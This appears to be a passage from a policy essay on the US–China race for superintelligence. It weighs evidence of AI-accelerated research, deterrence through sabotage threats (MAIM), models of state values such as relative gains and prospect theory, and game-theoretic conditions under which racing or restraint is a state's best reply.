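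Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Chinese developers have also said that their models are speeding up their research. If they are right, the acceleration benefits China as well as the United States.

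Overall, this is good evidence that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading laboratory, but none of it shows AI doing the research on its own.

### Can a lead of months become decisive?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that a lead of a few months could be enough for dominance. They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research without human help. A country that achieved this first could greatly expand its research effort and reach superintelligence while its rivals were still far behind. They therefore don't think today's small gap between the United States and China is good evidence that neither could pull far ahead.

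Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is seven months behind. However fast AI improves itself, the second country reaches each level of capability seven months after the first, but faster improvement widens the gap in capability between them. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival at any moment. If it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as capable. The leader would still have only seven months to use that advantage, unless it could slow the follower down.

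Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would be enough for dominance. They imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that whoever reaches some level first will dominate everyone below it, even a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They also cite an argument that such a gap would be hard to open, because each further advance takes more computing power and data, while followers can copy the leader. But they admit that AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors, in which case large leads could appear quickly.

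The two sides could both be right about how large a gap dominance requires. If progress became fast enough, a seven-month lead might equal 15 levels. They mainly disagree about whether AI research will speed up that much before it meets diminishing returns. METR's finding slightly favours Hendrycks and Khoja, but a doubling of the pace is far from enough. At 1.9 times the old rate, seven months would bring as much progress as about 13 months did before.

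In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country was far ahead in everything.

### From better AI to military superiority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome their nuclear forces too, and could then decide their fate. Only a strategic monopoly is dominance in the sense used here. The paper suggests that AI might produce one by, for example, finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers or greatly improving missile defence. It also stresses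 that superintelligence would speed up every later military invention, so a list of particular weapons may understate its effect.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence, in an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a nearly perfect defence, and could not test either plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could therefore not safely invade a nuclear power.

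Fearon's argument is strong if a state has had superior AI for only a short time, but weaker if it has had it for decades, since nobody can say what such a state might invent. A state seeking dominance would also have to trust its AI's prediction that an untested attack would succeed, and it could lose several cities because of a small error.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Their 2023 paper, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, draws on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses throughout an economy. Military gains come as a technology spreads, and an army has to build, buy and learn to use new equipment in large numbers. On this view, a country could have the best AI and still wait years for the drones and factories that would make it dominant. Progress in robotics has been fairly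 slow, which supports this view in the short term.

Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, doesn't settle the question, because the United States had already built those weapons and trained people to use them. His case depends on superintelligence compressing that work into a few years. It might do so for software, including cyberweapons, long before it could for ships, aircraft and missiles. If Ding and Dafoe are right about those physical weapons, a lead of seven months would almost certainly be too short.

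### Could rivals stop the leader?

A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this already restrains the great powers. A state that races for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of it or not. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that looked likely to succeed, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and this threat would deter every state from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attack. They think MAIM could be stable if states made clear in advance how they would escalate, placed data centres far from cities and let one another see what happened inside them.

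Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides this argument into three claims. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, takes the United States as the leader and gives each claim a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60 per cent).
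- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 per cent).

The product is about 25 per cent. Moving each figure up or down by ten percentage points would make it 39 or 15 per cent.

The first two claims matter most for the American chance of dominance. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States then backs down. The measured American lead is about seven months, so such a delay could remove nearly all of it.

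In support of the second claim, Delaney notes that China could not rely on American promises of restraint, because nothing would force a dominant United States to keep them. But China might also fear escalation or expect to catch up by copying. The fourth and fifth conditions for dominance are therefore in tension. If American companies secured their models so well that China had no hope of catching up, China would have more reason to attack.

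Researchers at RAND and IAPS have raised several objections to MAIM. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that a government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, or could tell when to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a mistake could start the war the policy was meant to prevent. He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own harder to damage.

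In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, including Iskander Rehman, pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or is attacked, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. In a separate critique, Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead and whether states would have the foresight to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals would fear one another's projects even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and clear rules for escalation would make a mistake less likely. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They think a threat can work without a precise threshold. They note that the United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear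 response, and that rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit. They also argue that large data centres are hard to hide or protect, and that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on defending them, leaving less for research.

The critics make the stronger case on whether MAIM would be stable, because its success depends on each government judging a rival's secret research correctly during a crisis. But even if the threat deterred nobody, an attack could still prevent dominance. For example, the objection that a state loses its project either way explains why it might race despite the threat, but doesn't show that the project would survive. Mazarr's doubts about whether China could do enough damage are more relevant here. If he is right, the fifth condition is easier to meet than Delaney's figures imply.

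The risk of attack also reduces the gain from racing, because an open bid for dominance is more likely to provoke an attack than slower development. The danger depends on what the rival believes, even if the belief is false. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack because it feared its opponent was close to being able to disarm it, even if no such ability was possible. A government that privately gives itself a 5 per cent chance of dominance could therefore provoke an attack by announcing that it intends to win.

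## How much is dominance worth to a state?

Two governments could agree on every probability in the running example and still disagree about whether to race if they value the outcomes differently. The table adds two invented states to the security-seeking one.

| State | Dominance | Balance | Subordination | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 55 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Share-seeking | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
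| Catastrophe-averse | 55 | 50 | 10 | −300 |

The share-seeking state values power in proportion to how much it holds. It holds half the power under balance and all of it under dominance, so it values dominance twice as much as balance. The catastrophe-averse state values every outcome as the security-seeking state does except catastrophe, which it considers far worse than subordination.

Suppose the rival holds back. If the state races, the chance of catastrophe is 0.15 as before, but let the chance of dominance be any number *p*. The chance of balance is then 0.85 − *p*. For the share-seeker, racing is worth

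100*p* + 50(0.85 − *p*) + 0.15 × 0 = 42.5 + 50*p*.

Holding back is worth 50, so the share-seeker should race if 50*p* is more than 7.5, which means a chance of dominance above 15 per cent. For the security-seeker, racing is worth

55*p* + 50(0.85 − *p*) + 0.15 × 0 = 42.5 + 5*p*.

This exceeds 50 only if *p* is more than 1.5, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. At the highest possible value of *p*, 0.85, racing is worth 46.75. For the catastrophe-averse state, racing is worth −2.5 + 5*p*, which is at most 1.75.

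The same steps with letters in place of numbers give a general rule. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe, and D, B and C are the values of dominance, balance and catastrophe, a state whose rival holds back should race when

*p* > *c* × (B − C) / (D − B).

The fraction is what the state could lose divided by what it could gain. It is 1 for the share-seeker, 10 for the security-seeker and 70 for the catastrophe-averse state.

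Here are the expected values with the original probabilities, including the case in which the rival races:

| State | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 45.5 | 50 | 26 | 18.5 |
| Share-seeking | 72.5 | 50 | 44 | 18.5 |
| Catastrophe-averse | 0.5 | 50 | −34 | −26.5 |

The share-seeker should race and the catastrophe-averse state should hold back, whatever their rivals do. The security-seeker should still copy its rival.

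### Power, wealth and diminishing returns

Aarne and Petrie calculate that dominance would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as balance if states valued territory and other resources in proportion to the amount. The multiple would be 2 for a state that held half of everything under balance and 10 for one that held a tenth, so on this view the weaker power has more to gain from dominance. If states care about little beyond keeping what they have, the multiple is close to 1. Aarne and Petrie's own figure of 1.5 is a compromise between these two views and is not based on any measurement.

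Valuing power in proportion to its amount makes most sense when there is a fixed amount to divide. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner thinks anything important enough for states to fight over is like a dollar that two people must split, so whatever one gets, the other does not.

Economists usually expect the value of a good to rise more slowly as someone gets more of it. Lieshout (1992) applies this to states in *Neo-institutional realism* to explain why they don't spend everything they have on becoming more secure.

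The engineer Eric Drexler used diminishing returns to argue against seeking dominance in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and a 2024 essay with the same title. Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources, and each values resources on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. If the total grows by 50 per cent, a party that keeps its half gains about 0.6 of a doubling, while one that takes 90 per cent gains 1.4 doublings and leaves the other much poorer than before. Each party therefore has a strong reason to seek the larger share in this case.

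Now suppose AI automates production and the total grows a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains almost 10 doublings. Taking 90 per cent would raise that gain to 10.8 doublings, and taking everything would raise it to 11. Nearly all of the gain comes from growth, which both parties can have. Trying to take everything also risks a war that could destroy the gain, and Drexler concludes that this risk gives the attempt a negative value.

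The security-seeker's figures happen to fit this argument closely. If today's holdings count as 0 and half of the enlarged total counts as 50, then all of it counts as 55. A state could therefore hold these values without being especially timid or peaceful, simply because it expected AI to make everyone rich. (Counting catastrophe as 0 would then mean that it leaves the state no worse off than today, which is very generous to racing.)

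The argument depends on when the state decides. On a logarithmic scale, going from half of the total to all of it adds one doubling, whether the total is 1 or 1,000, so the gain is worth as much after growth as before. But growth also makes the state's other prospects more valuable, which gives it more to lose by fighting. If two states could quarrel over shares without endangering the growth, they would have as much reason to quarrel as before.

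Drexler acknowledges part of this in a footnote. Most people on $100,000 a year would care more about doubling it than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithmic scale counts the two steps as equal. Drexler infers that value depends on people's starting point when they choose, and says the argument requires leaders to make, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. Governments rarely decide that way. If they choose year by year, considering perhaps 50 per cent growth at a time, taking the larger share will look tempting every time.

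### What states cannot share

A second reply is that security, unlike wealth, depends on how strong a state is relative to its rivals. If the world's energy supply grew a thousandfold, a state with half of it would have more energy than anyone has now. But in a world of two powers, a state with a tenth of the military strength would be in danger, however advanced its weapons were.

Drexler concedes that the wish for power over others "remains problematic", and that the value people place on status limits the argument somewhat. On security, the essay argues that defensive technology could protect a weaker state even when resources are very unequal. That may be right in the long run, but in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler puts the mass deployment of defensive systems last in the likely order of new abilities from advanced AI. Provably secure software comes early,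 followed by ways for states to check each other's weapons, and then by enormous productive capacity.

On that timetable, one state would for a time be able to use its new factories to make weapons while the other had no reliable defence. Drexler warns that a side that expected to lose might then resort to extreme measures, such as detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable data centres. So although the prospect of abundance is a good reason to want an agreement, it does not keep a state safe until the abundance arrives.

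Many theorists of international relations put security first. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential, wrote that "in anarchy, security is the highest end", where anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. On this view, states pursue wealth and power only once their survival is assured. Katzke and Futerman assume a version of it called defensive realism, in which states seek security rather than expansion. The security-seeker is a state of this kind.

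How much such a state values dominance depends on how far it trusts the balance to last. The figure of 50 applies to a lasting balance. If the balance instead has a 20 per cent chance of later collapsing into subordination, it is worth only 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 0.6 × 55 + 0.25 × 42 = 43.5, so the state should race. Racing becomes the better choice once the chance of collapse passes 15 per cent, provided that dominance itself would be permanent.

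A government that wants only safety can therefore still seek dominance. Waltz's principle doesn't settle the matter, because two security-seeking governments could disagree about how durable a balance with China would be. This is an old difficulty. Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, without an international sovereign, even states satisfied with the status quo find it hard to reach the goals they share.

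### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Waltz also wrote that insecure states considering a deal have to ask "Who will gain more?" If one side gets twice as much as the other, it might use the extra to damage or destroy its partner. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argued that critics of realism were too hopeful about cooperation because they had overlooked this worry. It cites Norway as evidence, which opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation until it became less worried about its share of the gains from trade with Sweden. If Norway and Sweden worried about relative gains, the United States and China surely will too.

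Grieco expressed the idea as a formula, which Lieshout examines:

value = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain).

The number *k*, which is always above zero, measures how much the state minds the gap. In Lieshout's example, a deal would bring a state 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which accepts it. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −10, and the state refuses it even though it would gain 25 units.

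The formula has a large effect on the running example. If both states start with the security-seeker's values, dominance gives the state 55 and its rival 10, so dominance is worth 55 + 45*k*. Balance stays at 50, and subordination falls to 10 − 45*k*. With *k* at 1, dominance is worth 100, the same as for the share-seeker. A much smaller *k* is enough to change the decision. At a 60 per cent chance of dominance, the state should race against a restrained rival once *k* exceeds 1/6. Once *k* exceeds 2/9, the state would prefer a catastrophe that ruins everyone to subordination.

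This may go further than Grieco intended, since he calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that all of them fear falling behind but only some want to get ahead for its own sake. If a state minds only the gaps that favour its rival, the value of dominance returns to 55, and the state should again hold back if its rival does. But if the rival races, the state has more reason to race too. With *k* at 1, the advantage of racing grows from 7.5 points to 16.5.

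Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether a concern for relative gains belongs among a state's preferences, and attributed it to the constraints that states face. Even a state that cares only about its own welfare will watch a rival's gains closely if the rival could use them to attack successfully, but it can ignore them otherwise.

Powell's approach is better for this decision. The running example already accounts for what a dominant rival might do, because it includes a chance of subordination and gives that outcome a low value. Subtracting more for the gap with the rival would count the same danger twice, unless the country's leaders also hate being second.

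In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Powell's model ignores other reasons for caring about relative gains. Duncan Snidal defended a proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. That is little comfort in the case of AI, where the contest is close to one between two states. Charles Lipson, whom Grieco counts among realism's critics, also expected states to be sensitive to relative gains where their security is involved.

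### Gains and losses from where a state stands

The value functions so far give an outcome the same value wherever the state starts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices do depend on the starting point. In their prospect theory, published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo. A loss matters more to them than an equal gain, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. So people tend to be cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

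Lieshout makes similar assumptions about states and complains that Grieco leaves out the status quo. A state may dislike that an ally will gain more from an alliance than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

The United States currently leads in AI. If its government treats that lead as normal, it will see balance as a loss, and holding back means accepting that loss for certain. Suppose the security-seeker's feelings about an outcome grow with the square root of its distance from the position the state considers normal, and losses count double. If that position is balance, dominance is a gain of 5 points, which feels like 2.2, and catastrophe is a loss of 50, which feels like −14.1. Against a restrained rival, the state would need a 95 per cent chance of dominance to race, which is impossible when racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.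 If the state considers dominance normal, balance feels like −4.5 and catastrophe like −14.8, and a 35 per cent chance of dominance would be enough for it to race.

A square root bends more sharply than the curve Kahneman and Tversky later fitted to their experiments. With their curve, this state would not race from either starting point, though it would come closer to racing from the second. The effect still runs in the same direction, which is a warning to any government that believes it already has, or deserves, supremacy. Prospect theory describes how people choose and gives no reason to think they choose well. Both versions of the example have the same outcomes, and only the government's idea of what is normal differs.

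### How bad would subordination be?

Katzke and Futerman note that under defensive realism, human extinction and being at an adversary's total mercy are both worst cases. In their example, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain dominance. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent chance of a worst case, compared with 20 per cent for not building, so the United States builds.

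The answer changes for a state that distinguishes between the two disasters. Suppose China would also lose control 10 per cent of the time. If the state does not build, the probability of balance is then 80 per cent, of subordination 18 per cent and of catastrophe 2 per cent. The security-seeker should still build, since building is worth 49.5 to it and not building is worth 41.8. For the catastrophe-averse state, building is worth 19.5 and not building 35.8, so it should not build.

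Nobody knows how a dominant state would treat the others. If Drexler is right about growth, a country left with only a tenth of the new total would still have 200 times its present resources. That outcome is worth about 38 on the scale that puts today at 0 and balance at 50. To justify a figure as low as 10, a government must value independence highly or doubt that the winner would leave it a tenth, and both positions are reasonable. A subordinate country would probably get no second chance, since an opponent that can eliminate it doesn't have to compete with it again.

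The security-seeker's choice depends little on the exact value it gives subordination. When its rival is racing, it should race unless it values subordination above 47.5, which is nearly as good as balance. This is because, in the running example, a second racer adds only five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and takes 20 off the chance of subordination. The catastrophe-averse state's choice is more sensitive to this value. If it lowered subordination from 10 to anything below −27.5, it should race against a racing rival, even though it still thought catastrophe was many times worse. A government should therefore be sure it means it when it describes life under its rival as unbearable, because that judgment can change whether it should race.

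### What a lead is worth short of dominance

A state may gain a large lead in AI without ever dominating anyone. The closest thing to dominance that political scientists have studied is primacy. Jervis defined it in *International Primacy* (1993) as being much more powerful than any other state by the usual crude measures, such as national income and the size of the armed forces. He asked whether the United States needed to strive for it. Huntington replied in *Why International Primacy Matters* (1993) that the answer seemed obvious, though the reasons for it might not be.

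The economic reasons turn out to be fairly weak. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, looked at three ways in which military primacy might make a country richer:

- Investors might prefer the safest country, but Drezner found little evidence that they do.
- Allies might pay for protection. The evidence for this was better, but mostly for periods with two great powers.
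- A dominant power might keep the world economy open and stable. This had the strongest support, but military strength played only a secondary part.

According to a reply summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, primacy brings clear benefits, including foreign investment, a global reserve currency and bargaining leverage. If AI produces two rival blocs, American allies may again be willing to pay for protection, so a lead could bring more than Drezner's findings suggest.

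Bargaining power may be worth more than any of this. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, and its rival expects 0.27. The rival must therefore offer concessions worth at least 0.08 to get an agreement, and could give up as much as 0.73 before racing became equally good for it. The leader might get much more than the minimum if it bargains well. Its ability to win a race gives it this bargaining power even if it never starts one.

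A lead also gives a state time to work on safety. For the security-seeker, moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to balance is worth as much as moving ten points from balance to dominance. For the catastrophe-averse state, it is worth as much as moving 70. Both should be willing to use most of a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner recommends. The share-seeker values the two shifts equally, so it has much less reason to slow down when it is ahead.

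Katzke and Futerman think the leader may not have this extra time for safety. They argue that China would probably learn of an American project and would refrain from attacking it only if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race. In that case the race would be very close, and neither side would have months to spare for safety. So a lead might be most useful when it is large enough to bargain with but too small to frighten the rival into attacking. It is hard to see how a government could aim for a lead of that size.

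### Whose values count?

The few leaders who decide for a state may want different things from the people they govern. A president who would be remembered for winning the race might have the share-seeker's values, while most citizens have the security-seeker's. Citizens would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe but gain little of the power from dominance, particularly if it stayed with whoever controlled the AI. In the running example, this president would race against a restrained rival, though the citizens would not want that.

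Leaders may also care less about the distant future. Lieshout assumes that states value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Dominance and extinction matter largely because either could last forever, and a government that thinks mainly about the next ten years will give little weight to that.

The interests of humanity differ from those of any state. The physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, and thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman, who cite him, call this position extreme and do not rely on it, but they agree that human survival matters more to humanity than American security does.

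An impartial observer who shared the security-seeker's values but gave both countries equal weight would reach a different answer from the state's, without going as far as Compton. If one country races and the other holds back, the racer gets 45.5 and the other gets 18.5, an average of 32. If both race, the average is 26. The observer would therefore want a country to hold back even when its rival was racing, although the country itself would do better by racing. Much of what the second racer gains comes at the first one's expense, and the extra danger falls on both.

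Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason for humanity to prefer balance. Many people would like an end to factory farming, for example, but each would rather spend their own money on private wants. They can all do better by agreeing to pay together. If power is spread widely, there are more people to make such bargains with, so Forethought tentatively favours a wide distribution.

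Advocates of racing will object to treating the two countries alike. Many of them think a world under American dominance would be far better for everyone than one under Chinese dominance, and Katzke and Futerman agree, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. An observer who values American dominance at 55 and Chinese dominance at 10 has the same values as a security-seeking American government, and would want the United States to race if China did. But if that observer also valued extinction at −300, they would want the United States to hold back even if China raced.

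## When is racing the best reply to a rival?

A state's best reply depends on how it ranks four situations: both states hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. The table shows what each situation is worth to the three states in the running example, assuming the rival has the same values.

| State | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
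| Share-seeking | 50 | 72.5 | 44 | 18.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Security-seeking | 50 | 45.5 | 26 | 18.5 | Trust dilemma |
| Catastrophe-averse | 50 | 0.5 | −34 | −26.5 | Holding back is always best |

Two share-seeking states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 44 points, though both would have got 50 by holding back. Even a state certain that its rival would hold back would gain 22.5 points by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example through penalties that cancel the gain from cheating.

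Two security-seeking states face a trust dilemma, in which each should copy the other. Their game has two *Nash equilibria*, meaning pairs of choices from which neither state would gain by switching alone. Both states hold back in the first and race in the second. Both prefer the first, and they can stay there without penalties as long as each is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

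A catastrophe-averse state should hold back even if its rival races, because racing too would lower its expected value by another 7.5 points. It still has a strong interest in what the rival does, since a racing rival lowers that value from 50 to −26.5.

The share-seekers could also be in a worse position than a prisoner's dilemma. They value an even chance of dominance or subordination at 55, which is more than they value balance. Both would therefore prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint if the race carried less than about a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe. The two sides would then have nothing to negotiate, a situation game theorists call *deadlock*.

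### What makes the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Three of RAND's present researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when it describes the race to AGI. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

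- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second, which includes what a country gains by adopting AGI that its rival has built.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace will be first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

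Holding back here means developing AGI more slowly, so it doesn't lead to balance, and one country still gets there before the other. The expected payoffs are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |
| The country holds back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |

To find what racing adds, subtract the bottom row from the top one. Against a rival that holds back, racing adds

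(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If the rival races, racing too adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a state's expected value. This leaves out the shared harm *c* because the rival's racing has already brought it on both countries.

The product is the extra chance of being first, 0.5 − *x*, multiplied by the extra value of being first, *A* − *B*. If being first is better than being second, the product is positive, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival. The best reply to a restrained rival depends on *c*. If the product is greater than *c*, racing is the best reply in both cases and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

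Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The product is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the payoffs for two values of *c* are:

| Situation | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| The country races alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| The country holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When *c* is 1, the country gains 0.6 by racing against a restrained rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, it loses 1.4 by doing so, and the game is a trust dilemma.

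In the model, if the rival holds back with probability *q*, racing adds 1.6 − *qc* on average, because the country's choice affects the shared cost only when the rival holds back. The country should therefore hold back if *q* is more than 1.6/*c*. This means it must be about 53 per cent sure that its rival will hold back when *c* is 3, but only 10 per cent sure when *c* is 16.

Copying can also change the game by making second place more valuable. If *B* were 8 instead of 2, the product would fall to 0.4, and a cost of 1 would be enough to create a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues mention that being second might even be better than being first, in which case neither country would have a reason to race.

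They also list many things the model leaves out. It treats the countries as identical and equally well informed, and it keeps *c* the same whether one or both race. It therefore cannot represent the catastrophe-averse state, which holds back when its rival races because a second racer would add to the danger.

### What countries earn before AGI arrives

Governments can change course while a race is under way, so Abraham and colleagues also built a version of the game with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries gain something from ordinary progress in AI and go on to the next round. If AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs above and the game ends.

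Suppose first that each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Let *C* be what a country earns per round when both hold back, and *F* what it earns when it races alone. Holding back is then the best reply to a restrained rival if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With *c* at 1, the part in square brackets is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *p* is 0.9 and the left side is about 0.07. A country should then hold back if restraint earns it at least about 0.07 more per round than racing alone would. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint must earn at least 0.6 more. Interim earnings matter more when AGI is further away, because the countries expect to collect them for longer.

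This condition may be hard to meet. A country that speeds up alone will have better AI to sell, so it may well earn more than it would under mutual restraint.

Even then, both countries can keep holding back if each responds to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both hold back until one races, and both race from then on. Suppose each country earns 1 per round while both hold back, 1.5 if it races alone, 0.5 while both race and nothing if it holds back alone. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, each country can expect nine rounds of earnings before AGI arrives. Continued restraint is therefore worth 6 + 9 × 1 = 15.

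A country that cheats has a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in that round, an outcome worth 6.6. Otherwise it earns 1.5 and enters a mutual race worth 5 + 9 × 0.5 = 9.5. Cheating is therefore worth 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × (1.5 + 9.5) = 10.56, well below 15. It gives the country a head start for only one round, but the lower earnings and the shared danger last until AGI arrives.

Cheating becomes more attractive as AGI gets closer. With these earnings, a country does better by cheating once the chance of AGI arriving in the next round exceeds about 59 per cent. An agreement could therefore last for years and then fail just before AGI arrived, when both countries needed it most. The trigger also works only if each country notices the other's cheating within a round. METR found that AI research was speeding up at Anthropic, and if research keeps speeding up, governments will have less time to notice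 cheating and respond.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing in four steps. They begin with the payoffs as they think advocates of racing see them, then change one figure at a time. They ask readers to focus on how the figures rank, not on their exact sizes.

| Step | Both hold back | A state races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
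|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The advocates' view is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They list five routes to catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
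- People who control AGI misuse it.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of disruptions adds up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand power to AI.

Making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only the takeover risk. Several of the other risks need laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up at will. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability.

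These arguments make a race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. The two are both worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. A state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

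The case for holding back now depends on influencing the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's restraint makes its rival much less likely to race, partly because racing would convince the rival that it had to race too. Their figures show how large this influence must be. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability 0.3 if the state raced. Racing would then be worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Holding back would be worth more only if it raised the probability of the rival's restraint above 0.53, since 0.53 × 3 is about 1.6. An effect of that size is possible, but only if the rival can see what the state is doing before committing itself.

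They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic.

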